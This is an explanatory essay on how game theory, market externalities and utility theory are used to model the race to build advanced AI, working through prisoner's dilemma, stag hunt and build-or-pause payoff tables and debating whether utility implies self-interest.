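# Game theory, markets and utility as models of AI risk: what they assume and how well they predict

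## The dispute, and the tools of game theory and economics it turns on

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Writers on the risks of advanced AI borrow heavily from it and from economics when they discuss who will build the most powerful systems and how carefully. In July 2026, the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the position of the leading American AI companies "the classic prisoner's dilemma". The argument was that AI might be safer if everyone slowed down together, but any company or country that slowed alone would risk defeat.

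That label implies more than competition between the companies. It implies that each company would race even if it knew the others were going to slow down, and that every company would prefer a general slowdown to a general race. Both are claims about how the companies rank the possible outcomes. Critics of this framing think the ranking usually comes from the person who built the model, and that assumptions about rivalry and selfishness are then mistaken for findings. Defenders think economic models are the best available way to predict what developers and AI systems will do, and that the same models can show when holding back is rational.

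### Players, payoffs and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and payoffs. A player is any party whose choice affects the result, such as a company or a government. A strategy is a player's plan for every point at which it has to choose. If all players choose once and at the same time, a strategy is just that one choice. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player, based on everything that player cares about. Till Grüne-Yanoff's *Game Theory*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives money, winning and feeling guilty as examples of what an outcome may include.

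In the simplest games, the payoff numbers only show the order in which each player prefers the outcomes. Any other numbers in the same order describe the same game, and one player's 2 can't be compared with another player's 2.

Suppose two AI laboratories, A and B, must each either slow down or race. Neither sees the other's choice in advance, and they cannot sign a binding agreement. The table uses Grüne-Yanoff's numbers for the prisoner's dilemma, with A's payoff first in each cell.

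| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 2 by slowing and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning it gives A more whatever B does. The table is symmetrical, so racing is dominant for B as well, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 2 by both slowing.

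The bottom-right cell is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If either laboratory alone switched to slowing, its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. No other cell is an equilibrium, because a laboratory that is slowing can always gain by racing. Its payoff would rise from 2 to 3 in the top-left cell and from 0 to 1 in the two mixed cells.

The name comes from a story about two bank robbers held in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. Steven Kuhn points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) that a player needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way, without guessing at the other's motives or assuming that the other is rational.

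If each player's payoff for racing while the other slows falls from 3 to 1, perhaps because a laboratory gains very little by winning with an unsafe system, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| A races | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

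A now does best by matching B. If B slows, A gets 2 by slowing and 1 by racing; if B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. The same holds for B, so neither laboratory has a dominant strategy any more. Leaving aside random choices, the game has two equilibria, one where both slow and one where both race. A laboratory that switched alone would fall from 2 to 1 in the first and from 1 to 0 in the second. When one slows and the other races, the outcome is not an equilibrium, because either laboratory would gain by switching to match the other.

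The obstacle here is assurance, because A needs to be confident enough that B will slow before slowing makes sense. The usual way to work out how confident is to compare the expected utility of each option, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. This requires payoffs that measure how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. If B slows with probability *q*, slowing gives A an average of 2*q* and racing gives it 1 for certain, so A should slow when *q* is above one half. Kuhn's version of the stag hunt gives each player 4 for succeeding together and 3 for going it alone, which raises the threshold to three quarters. At that threshold, two players who would both rather cooperate may well fail to.

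In the Axios sentence, the reporters gave grounds for thinking that a joint slowdown beats a joint race and that slowing alone is worst. The two tables show that both statements are true of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The games differ in whether a company would rather race when its rivals have slowed, which the sentence doesn't cover.

Other payoff orderings are possible. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a repeated race in which, in each round, two unsafe players got 2 points each and two safe players got 1 each. Unsafe play was dominant and hurt nobody within a single round, so the round was not a dilemma. Game theorists call such a game Deadlock. The dilemma came from a risk of losing everything, which grew over the race. Over the whole race, two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each. Two who were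 always unsafe could expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding that loss, so they did worse than the safe pair once the chance of loss passed about 13 percent.

### Markets, prices and externalities

A market is an arrangement in which people exchange goods or services by agreement, and a price is what the buyer gives up in the exchange. Prices can restrain a company's conduct, because wasting resources raises its costs and selling a poor product loses it customers. They do so only to the extent that the buyer or seller bears the costs of that conduct.

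An externality is a harm or benefit to people who took no part in the decision that caused it. If a developer sells access to a poorly tested model and a criminal uses it to attack a hospital, the price of access didn't account for the harm to patients. *Game Theory*, a chapter of the online textbook AI Safety Book, gives pollution and climate change as cases where it is hard to make those who cause such harm pay for it in full.

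Externalities can produce a prisoner's dilemma among many players. For example, each of ten companies might have a shortcut that earns it $5 million but costs every company, itself included, $1 million. Each company gains $4 million by taking its shortcut, whatever the others do. But if all ten do so, each earns $5 million and loses $10 million.

Kuhn uses a story about caps to show that a similar problem underlies ordinary trade. Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Each does better by keeping their own cap, whatever the other does, though both prefer a swap to no swap. Markets work where something, such as a shop counter, a contract or a reputation, leads people to trade anyway. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether anything comparable exists for AI developers, or for AI systems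 that trade with one another.

### Three things that people call "utilitarian"

Much of the quarrel comes from one family of words. "Utility", "utility maximiser" and "utilitarian" can refer to at least three separate things.

A utility function represents an agent's preferences with numbers, giving outcome X a higher number than outcome Y exactly when the agent prefers X to Y. Those preferences can be selfish or unselfish. For example, a thief has a utility function, and so does a nurse who ranks outcomes entirely by how her patients fare.

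Another is narrow self-interest, which means caring only about one's own wealth, power or survival. This is a claim about what an agent wants, and it doesn't follow from the agent having a utility function.

Utilitarianism is the ethical view that the right act is the one with the greatest total welfare. It is close to the opposite of selfishness, because it counts a stranger's welfare exactly as much as one's own and can require large sacrifices. To add up welfare, one must also compare how much different people gain and lose. Grüne-Yanoff stresses that such comparisons play no part in standard game theory.

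People who confuse these end up arguing past each other. The introduction to *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?* (2026), a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode on AI and trust, described game theory as holding that "cooperation and virtue are irrational". The stag hunt is a counterexample, because the best reply to cooperation in that game is to cooperate. Defenders of game theory make the same mistake if they say that "utility" can cover any motive but then base the payoffs on market share alone, which assumes self-interest.

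Unselfish players can also get stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two laboratories sincerely believes the world will be safer if it leads. Both may then race for humanity's sake and reach an outcome that both consider worse for humanity than if neither had raced. Replacing greedy executives with kind ones would therefore not necessarily change the payoffs.

### The critique and the counter-argument

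The critics' case has four premises.

1. The models assume competition. Whoever writes down two players with opposed interests has settled that there is a contest before any analysis begins. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI (2025)* quotes a blunt version of this complaint, according to which the American–Chinese race for AI dominance began as a fiction promoted almost entirely in the West.
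2. The models assume self-interest. In practice, critics say, modellers fill in payoffs with profit, power and survival, and leave out promises, duties and fair play, an objection that Amadae (2015), in *Prisoners of Reason*, has pressed against game theory in general.
3. AI systems and their developers need not fit. A company is a crowd of people with different aims, and an AI system may have no stable ranking of outcomes for a payoff to summarise.
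4. Using the models makes their assumptions come true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* gives an example: even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold.

Defenders answer with four premises of their own.

1. Developers do face rivals. When the heads of competing AI companies agreed in September 2026 that development should slow, Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles.
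2. Payoffs can hold any motive. If a company's leaders care about keeping promises or about the survival of humanity, the modeller should put that into the numbers.
3. No other tool gives testable predictions. A table of payoffs rules some conduct out, so that observers can catch it being wrong. A general appeal to trust or to human nature rules out very little.
4. The models also show when restraint is stable. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, is so dangerous that it has the stag hunt's two equilibria. Roussel and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise find conditions under which a moratorium serves a state's own interest.

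It is hard to deny that developers have rivals, but as the two tables show, rivalry alone does not determine which game they are playing. Critics can therefore accept the rivalry and still object to the label "prisoner's dilemma". But critics also object both that race models do not fit people's behaviour and that the models make people race. If the models do make people race, they will eventually describe those people correctly, so both objections can hold only while behaviour is still changing.

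The defenders' claim that the theory is testable is hard to reconcile with their view that payoffs can include anything the players care about. If a prediction fails, a modeller can always say that the players cared about something else and so were playing a different game. Grüne-Yanoff reports the charge that this leaves the theory without content, and the charge has force unless the modeller fixes the payoffs before looking at what people do.

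The earliest experiment had a version of this problem. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times to see whether they would learn to reach the equilibrium. By Kuhn's account, they did not settle into constant defection. Nash commented that a long series of rounds is a different game from a single round, so the result did not show that defecting in a single round would be irrational. He was right, but his reply also shows how much people can disagree about which game someone was playing.

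Of the four claims, the claim that no other tool will do is the most open to challenge. The political scientists Donald Green and Ian Shapiro argued in 1994 that rational choice theory, which includes game theory, had produced almost no new claims about politics that survived careful testing. Its defenders replied that Green and Shapiro had chosen their examples unfairly and set a standard that successful natural sciences would fail. Grüne-Yanoff takes a more modest position than either side, describing game theory as a menu of tools that work well in certain circumstances. On that view, the useful question about any model of AI risk is whether its tools work well in the circumstances it describes.

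### Where people use the models

The most familiar use of these tools is to describe how developers and states behave. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation brings the highest growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar payoff table to set out how advocates of racing must believe the payoffs are ordered, then disputes that order.

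Researchers also apply the models to AI systems themselves. An AI agent, a system that acts over many steps with limited supervision, may have to bargain, trade or share resources with people and other agents, or advise somebody who does. *GT-HarmBench (2026)* is a set of test scenarios built on this idea. It models a defence minister's negotiation with a rival state over limits on autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. One question here is whether an AI system behaves like a player with payoffs at all.

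The remaining use is in weighing benefit against risk for society as a whole, where there may be no opponent and the calculation is a single sum. Suppose a new system has a 90 percent chance of bringing benefits worth 100 and a 10 percent chance of a disaster worth minus 500. The expected value is 90 minus 50, or 40, so going ahead is worthwhile by this measure. If the disaster were worth minus 1,000, the expected value would be minus 10, and going ahead would not be worthwhile.

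## Whether utility means self-interest

Expected-value calculations need a number for how good or bad each outcome is. The standard way to find these numbers for a single agent comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) founded game theory. Their result explains what it means to call a person, a company or an AI system a utility maximiser. The method works the same way whatever the agent's preferences are about, which settles part of the dispute over whether utility means self-interest.

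### How preferences become numbers

Take a nurse who cares only about how many of her three patients recover. She can compare outcomes, such as one recovery and two recoveries. She can also compare lotteries, which are gambles that give each outcome some probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to her if her preferences meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
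- Transitivity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if she ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good, in her eyes, as getting Y for certain.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble containing X to the same gamble with Y in its place.

To find her utilities, we assign 1 to the best outcome (three recoveries) and 0 to the worst (none). We then look for the gamble between those two that she finds as good as one certain recovery. If that gamble offers a 40 percent chance of three recoveries, one recovery has a utility of 0.4. In this example, the same procedure gives two recoveries a utility of 0.75.

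She now must choose between treatment A, which saves one patient for certain, and treatment B, which has an even chance of saving two or none. Independence lets her replace each outcome with the gamble she finds equally good. Treatment A is then equivalent to a 40 percent chance of three recoveries, and treatment B to half of a 75 percent chance, or 37.5 percent. She should therefore prefer A, which also has the higher expected utility (0.4 compared with 0.375).

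Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that for any agent whose preferences meet the four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

None of the conditions depends on who benefits, so a thief could have the same utility function for hauls as the nurse has for recoveries. The function also doesn't explain why either of them has those preferences. The economist Herbert Gintis and the computational social scientist Dirk Helbing, who defended the approach, wrote that it "expresses but does not explain" preferences.

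The axioms do rule out some behaviour. In a problem devised by the French economist Maurice Allais, many people choose a guaranteed $1 million over a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from each option, so this pattern violates the independence axiom. Someone who chooses this way has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, whether or not they are selfish.

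### Reading preferences off choices

Economists can rarely interview people about lotteries, and many distrust what people say about their own wants. Revealed preference theory therefore infers preferences from choices. If someone takes X when Y was available, the theorist records a preference for X over Y. Enough consistent choices produce a ranking, and the theorist can then assign numbers to it.

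The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pointed out in *Rational Fools* (1977) that if utility is defined as the ranking that fits a person's choices, any consistent person appears to maximise their own utility, whether they are an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. He called this "definitional egoism". The phrase "own utility" can mislead because it sounds like "own benefit", but here it means only that ranking.

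The method also changes what the axioms mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory*, completeness holds automatically if preferences are just a record of choices, because a person who has to choose always chooses something. If a preference is instead a judgement that one option is better, as most philosophers understand it, a person may have no settled preference.

In the prisoner's dilemma, laboratory A prefers both laboratories slowing down to both racing, but it can't choose between those outcomes because each also depends on laboratory B. If A expects B to race, A does best by racing, and the same is true in the stag hunt. An observer who sees both laboratories racing therefore can't tell from their choices which game they are in. The observer needs other evidence, such as what the laboratories' leaders say in private or what one laboratory does when the other actually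 slows down.

### Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment

Sen argued against a principle that the economist Francis Edgeworth stated in 1881, that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest". Edgeworth did not believe this of people in general. He thought the typical person of his century was an "impure egoist", but that moral considerations carried little weight in war and trade. A modeller of an AI race might say something similar, since the models describe rival companies and states. Sen answered that there is a lot of room between caring only about oneself and caring about everyone equally, since people also act for their families, colleagues, communities and social classes.

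Sen also explained why economists kept using an assumption they thought false. They had inherited the question of whether selfish behaviour could produce good results for everyone, and answering it requires assuming selfishness, whether or not real people are selfish. Similarly, a race model can correctly show what purely self-interested developers would do without providing any evidence that real developers are purely self-interested.

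Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people. Suppose you learn that a government is torturing prisoners. If knowing this makes you ill, Sen calls your concern sympathy, because the prisoners' welfare affects your own. If you feel no worse off but think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, he calls it commitment. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, distinguish both from narrow self-interest, in which a person's welfare depends only on the goods they personally enjoy.

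Sen regarded action based on sympathy as egoistic in an important sense, since a person who relieves someone else's pain also relieves their own. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, takes this to mean that the person acts for the welfare they expect to gain and would not act without it. By contrast, Sen's first definition of commitment requires a person to choose an act that they believe will leave them worse off than some available alternative. His wider definition also includes an act that happens to be best for the person, provided they would have chosen it even if it were not.

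He illustrated the difference with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains that this was unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first boy says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, because that is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoyed the other's pleasure, he lost nothing when the second boy took the large one. His anger suggests that he would have taken the small one because he thought he ought to. In a separate chapter on the story, Peacock discusses the philosopher Geoffrey Brennan's doubt that it shows commitment, and considers whether the boy is following a norm.

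Sen thought commitment mattered mainly because it "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Much of economics treats the two as the same, and so infers a person's welfare from their choices. When people act on commitment, an observer can't infer one from the other.

Sen thought that a single ranking could not represent welfare, moral judgement and choice at once, and that someone who saw no difference between them would be a "rational fool". He proposed adding rankings of rankings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), an essay on his argument, gives the example of a person who prefers lamb but wishes they preferred vegetarian food. The wish may lead them to choose the vegetarian dish, in which case a single ranking based on taste would wrongly predict lamb. The added rankings complicate the theory, and Sen accepted that observers could not measure the importance of commitment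 from choices alone.

### Whether rewriting the payoffs answers the objection

Defenders reply that a modeller should put such motives into the payoffs. The game theorist Ken Binmore has made this argument about concern for other players, and it applies to commitment too.

The reply is easy to apply to the prisoner's dilemma between laboratories A and B, where each gets 2 if both slow down and 3 if it races while the other slows. Suppose the two have promised each other to slow down, and the leaders of each would mind betraying a partner who kept the promise as much as losing 2 points. The payoff for racing while the other slows then falls from 3 to 1, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The modeller has represented a moral motive with ordinary payoffs, and the prediction changes from certain racing to a problem of assurance, in which each laboratory will slow down only if it is confident enough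 that the other will.

Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, was not satisfied by such replies. The economist Gary Becker and others had widened self-interest to include concern for other people, but still treated rationality as the pursuit of self-interest alone. Sen argued that people can have good reasons to pursue other objectives, and can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals.

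Amadae's more technical objection is that payoffs attach to outcomes, which players in a game judge without regard to how they came about, whereas a duty not to cheat concerns how someone wins. One answer is to describe the outcomes in more detail, so that "winning by cheating" and "winning fairly" have different payoffs. This often works, but it is hard to reconcile with the theorem. The theorem requires preferences over every lottery, including lotteries in which a die settles whether someone has broken a promise, and if a die settles it, the person has hardly broken a promise at all. The formal theory can therefore include concern for others quite easily, but some duties fit it poorly.

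Hodgson (2025), in *Altruism and morality*, argues that utility maximisation is incompatible with altruism because altruism can involve a net loss to the giver, and a utility maximiser never willingly accepts a loss of utility. This argument works only if utility means the giver's own benefit. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, utility represents how a person ranks their options. A parent who dives into a freezing river to save a child ranks the rescue above their own safety, so they choose the option with the highest utility even if they lose a great deal of welfare.

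Hodgson's other charge is more damaging. He separates two claims that people often confuse. One, which experiments can test, is that people maximise an explicit reward such as money. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so someone who wanted only money would accept any offer above zero. In cross-cultural experiments that Gintis co-authored, players rarely settled on that result, and behaviour varied between societies.

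The other claim is that people maximise utility, and the ultimatum game can't refute it, because a player who rejects a low offer may get utility from punishing unfairness. If someone picks an option worth $4 over one worth $5, a theorist can suppose that they enjoy losing or like to see others win. If a diner orders steak one day and fish the next, the theorist can suppose that a news report about diseased cattle came in between. Because nobody can observe utility directly, a theorist can always propose a hidden preference that fits the choice. Hodgson concludes that the theory's apparent success comes from the assumptions people add to it, though he allows that it may still be a useful starting point.

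Sen was more cautious on this point. Someone who chooses X over Y and then does the opposite violates the theory's consistency requirement, so in principle observers could show that the theory is false. In practice, people like variety and their tastes change, which makes real inconsistency hard to identify. He expected that, if polled, some economists would call the theory unfalsifiable, some would call it falsifiable but not yet falsified, and others would call it plainly false.

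A modeller can still make testable predictions by choosing a motive, measuring its strength in one setting, and holding that strength fixed when predicting behaviour in another.

### Scarcity and human nature

Amadae, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki, makes a broader criticism. In her January 2026 interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she disputed several assumptions, including that value comes from scarcity and that strategic competition is human nature. She also argues that the models make people behave as the models describe.

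She complains that game theory reduces everything valuable to scarce goods, which one player gains only if another loses. Center for Humane Technology's *The World That Game Theory Built*, a summary of the interview, quotes her saying "most of what we value is actually these positive sum goods", such as friendship and love, which people do not use up by sharing.

The formal theory does not assume that players are selfish, and it makes one player's gain always the other's loss only in zero-sum games. In the stag hunt, both players get their best result by cooperating. The prisoner's dilemma is a dilemma only because both players would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. A utility function can also rank friendship above money, or rank an outcome higher because both players have more of something.

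Amadae has stronger evidence about how people apply the theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern concentrated on two-person games over a fixed prize, and von Neumann set the precedent of treating a tangible reward as the measure of what a player wants. Amadae traces this habit through *Games and Decisions* (1957), an influential early textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, which presents a prisoner's dilemma in dollars and then converts the dollars directly into utility.

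Another of her examples is a "high-stakes" prisoner's dilemma from the philosopher Richmond Campbell. If only one prisoner confesses, that prisoner goes free with $10,000 and the other dies slowly under torture. If neither confesses, each goes free with $1,000. If both confess, both die quickly but painfully. Campbell took the material rewards as the players' preferences. Amadae observes that many readers would rather both went free with $1,000 than collect $10,000 by sending the other to be tortured. For people with those preferences, the game is a stag hunt, even though the rewards are the same.

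The formal theory also gives little support to the charge about human nature. Economists have used utility functions to describe the behaviour of rats, and one of them, Gordon Tullock, extended the approach to organisms from bacteria to bears. Hodgson considers this breadth a weakness, because a framework that fits a bacterium can't tell us much about people. For the same reason, the framework can't include a claim that people are ruthless by nature.

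In applied economics, though, many mainstream economists from the 1950s to the 1990s held self-interest and the maximising of explicit rewards as articles of faith, according to Hodgson. Amadae disputes the idea that such behaviour is natural. She told the Center for Humane Technology that her students in Finland, a country with high levels of trust, "just cooperate" when she teaches the prisoner's dilemma. Her anecdote doesn't show what the same students would do with large sums at stake, but like the ultimatum experiments, it suggests that people's behaviour depends partly on where they live. In game theory's terms, the students may not have been in a prisoner's dilemma at all, because their preferences may have differed from the payoffs on the board.

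### One set of money payoffs, several games

The effect of unselfish preferences can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Mutual cooperation pays $3 each, and mutual defection pays $1 each. Now suppose that each player values a dollar for the other at a fraction *a* of a dollar for themselves. A player with *a* = 0 is entirely selfish, and one with *a* = 1 counts both people's money equally. Adding the two amounts gives each player these payoffs:

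| Player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3*a* | 5*a* |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + *a* |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 + 3*a* is more than 5, so *a* must be above 2/3. If the other player defects, cooperating is better when 5*a* is more than 1 + *a*, so *a* must be above 1/4. These two thresholds divide the values of *a* into three ranges.

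| Value of *a* | Best choice | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Defect, whatever the other does | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | The opposite of the other's choice | Chicken |
| Above 2/3 | Cooperate, whatever the other does | No dilemma |

Players can face a prisoner's dilemma without being selfish. Two players who value each other's dollar at 20 cents can still each do better by defecting, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

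The middle range is named after a story about two drivers who speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but both do worst if neither does. In each of the two equilibria without random choices, one player cooperates and the other defects. In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random. When *a* is one half, each of them cooperates two thirds of the time, so both defect in one case out of nine. People who care about each other a fair amount can therefore still end up with the result that both like least.

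These figures also show how a model with a fixed motive can fail. Many people cooperate only if the other person does. Amadae's advice in the Center for Humane Technology interview, to ask yourself whether you would cooperate if the other person already had, describes such a person. No value of *a* fits them with these money payoffs, because anyone who prefers to cooperate with a cooperator must have *a* above 2/3, and the model implies that they would then cooperate with a defector too. A modeller could add a dislike of betraying trust, which would turn the game into a stag hunt, but would then have to test that motive on new cases to answer Hodgson's charge.

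Even less concern for the other player can be enough to change the result. In Luce and Raiffa's dollar game, mutual cooperation earns each player $5 and mutual defection costs each $3, while a lone defector gains $6 and a lone cooperator loses $4. If each player values a dollar for the other at more than 1/9 of a dollar of their own, or about 11 cents, cooperation is the better choice whatever the other does, and the textbook dilemma disappears. Luce and Raiffa excluded this possibility by assuming that the players cared only about their own money. Amadae notes that they were open about this assumption and conceded that some readers might find it "too gross an abuse of the utility notion".

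Copying the dollar amounts into the table sets *a* to zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms also allow any other value, so the selfishness in such a model comes from whoever filled in the payoffs. The same is true of a model of AI development that counts only profit, or only the prize for finishing first.

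## Which game the AI race is

After deciding whose interests count, a modeller must still estimate how much winning is worth, how bad a disaster would be and how likely it is. Those estimates determine whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers study the question with race models, games in which AI developers or states competing to be first choose how much safety to give up for speed.

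### The first race model

Later researchers usually start from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

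A team that wins safely gets 1, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 minus its enmity towards that winner. This means a team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with total enmity finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is total. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the trailing team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.3. That gives the trailing team almost a 30 percent chance of a safe win, when it would otherwise get nothing. It gains by overtaking whenever the leader's safety level is higher than the leader's advantage of 0.2, so the leader can't go above 0.2 without losing the race. The chance of disaster is then 80 percent. If enmity is one half, the trailing team gets some benefit when the leader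 wins safely. It then overtakes only if the leader's safety level is above 0.4, so the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent.

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, they found that the danger also grows when teams know more about each other. In the example, the trailing team knows how far behind it is, so it can work out exactly how much safety to give up.

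No outcome in this model has a payoff below 0, so a disaster can't be worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. Many people who worry about AI would reject that ranking, and changing it can change which game the race is.

### When building alone pays

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, contains a simple model without that limit. Two rivals each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. Winning is worth *W* and losing −*W*. The winner has probability *q* of losing control of its AI, which would reduce each side's payoff by *D*. If both pause, each gets 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

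If A builds alone, it gets *W* with probability 1 − *q* and −*D* with probability *q*. If B builds alone, A gets −*W* or −*D* with the same probabilities. If both build, A's expected gain from winning and expected loss from B winning cancel out, which leaves only the expected harm from losing control.

| Payoff to A | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0 | −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* |
| A builds | (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* | −*qD* |

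If B builds, A does better by building too. The difference is (1 − *q*)*W*, which is positive unless loss of control is certain. If B pauses, A does better by building only if

(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* > 0.

Adding *q*(*W* + *D*) to both sides gives *W* > *q*(*W* + *D*), so the condition is

*q* < *W* / (*W* + *D*).

Below this threshold, building is the dominant strategy. Both sides still prefer mutual pausing, worth 0, to mutual building, worth −*qD*, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above the threshold, each side does best by matching the other, and the game is a stag hunt.

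If losing control is as bad as winning is good (*D* = *W*), the threshold is 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is *W*/(10*W*), or 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who had argued that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That figure is right for someone who thinks *D* equals *W*, but few people who fear human extinction would agree. Ash also argued that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a country can build a bomb without using it, whereas building a superintelligence amounts to firing it. A country that had paused could not then retaliate. This makes it very dangerous to pause while a rival builds, but it doesn't affect whether to build while a rival pauses, and the threshold depends only on that choice.

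Above the threshold, a mutual pause is stable, but each side needs enough confidence in the other to begin it. If B pauses, A gains *qD* − (1 − *q*)*W* by pausing as well. If B builds, A loses (1 − *q*)*W* by pausing. A should therefore pause only if the probability that B will pause is above (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). When *D* is nine times *W*, A needs to be 63 percent sure that B will pause if the risk of losing control is 15 percent, and 44 percent sure if it is 20 percent. Just above the 10 percent threshold, A needs to be almost certain. A treaty that lets each side check on the other is therefore most useful when the risk is just high enough to make restraint worthwhile.

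### What changes the threshold

The derivation assumes that there is one winner, that the rivals are equally matched and have the same amount to gain and lose, and that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. It also assumes that the rivals lose nothing by pausing together. The examples below keep *D* at nine times *W* and change one assumption at a time.

If the losing side loses only half of *W*, perhaps because the winner shares some of the benefits, the threshold stays at 10 percent. However, when the risk is below about 3 percent, both sides now prefer a race to a pause, which makes the game Deadlock. If there can be several winners, so that coming second is worth half as much as coming first, the range of risks that produces Deadlock is wider still. But the gain from joining a rival's race falls to a quarter, so a side that expects its rival to build has much less to fear from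 staying out.

Unequal rivals may disagree about which game they are in. If one of them would win an open race four times out of five, it prefers racing to a mutual pause whenever the risk is below about 6 percent, while the weaker rival always prefers the pause.

The assumption about the winner's AI makes the largest difference. Suppose each side's AI has an independent chance *q* of escaping control, and either escape would be a catastrophe for both sides. Joining a rival's race then adds a second source of danger, so it is worthwhile only if *q* is below *W*/*D*, or about 11 percent. Above that level, pausing is best whatever the rival does. An author's comment under the post calls this game Harmony and mentions it as a possibility if a loser's AI is dangerous too. Under this assumption, the game is a stag hunt only if *q* is between 10 and 11 percent.

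Both sides may also lose something in a mutual pause. One reader of the post pointed out that fast progress could let an individual leader live far longer instead of dying of old age. If a mutual pause reduces each side's payoff by half of *W*, the threshold rises from 10 to 15 percent.

### Models of states that can slow down

Real governments can do more than build or stop. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that decide how fast to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country follows either a baseline plan or an accelerated plan that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first, and if either accelerates, both bear a shared cost *c*.

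For example, suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, and a country on the baseline plan has a one in four chance of beating an accelerating rival. If both follow the baseline plan, each can expect 6. If only one accelerates, it can expect 8 − *c* and its rival 4 − *c*. If both accelerate, each can expect 6 − *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 2. If *c* is above 2, the game has two equilibria, like a stag hunt, and the countries need to coordinate on the better one. In general, the threshold for *c* is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *A* and *B* are the payoffs for coming first and second and *x* is the baseline country's chance of beating an accelerating rival.

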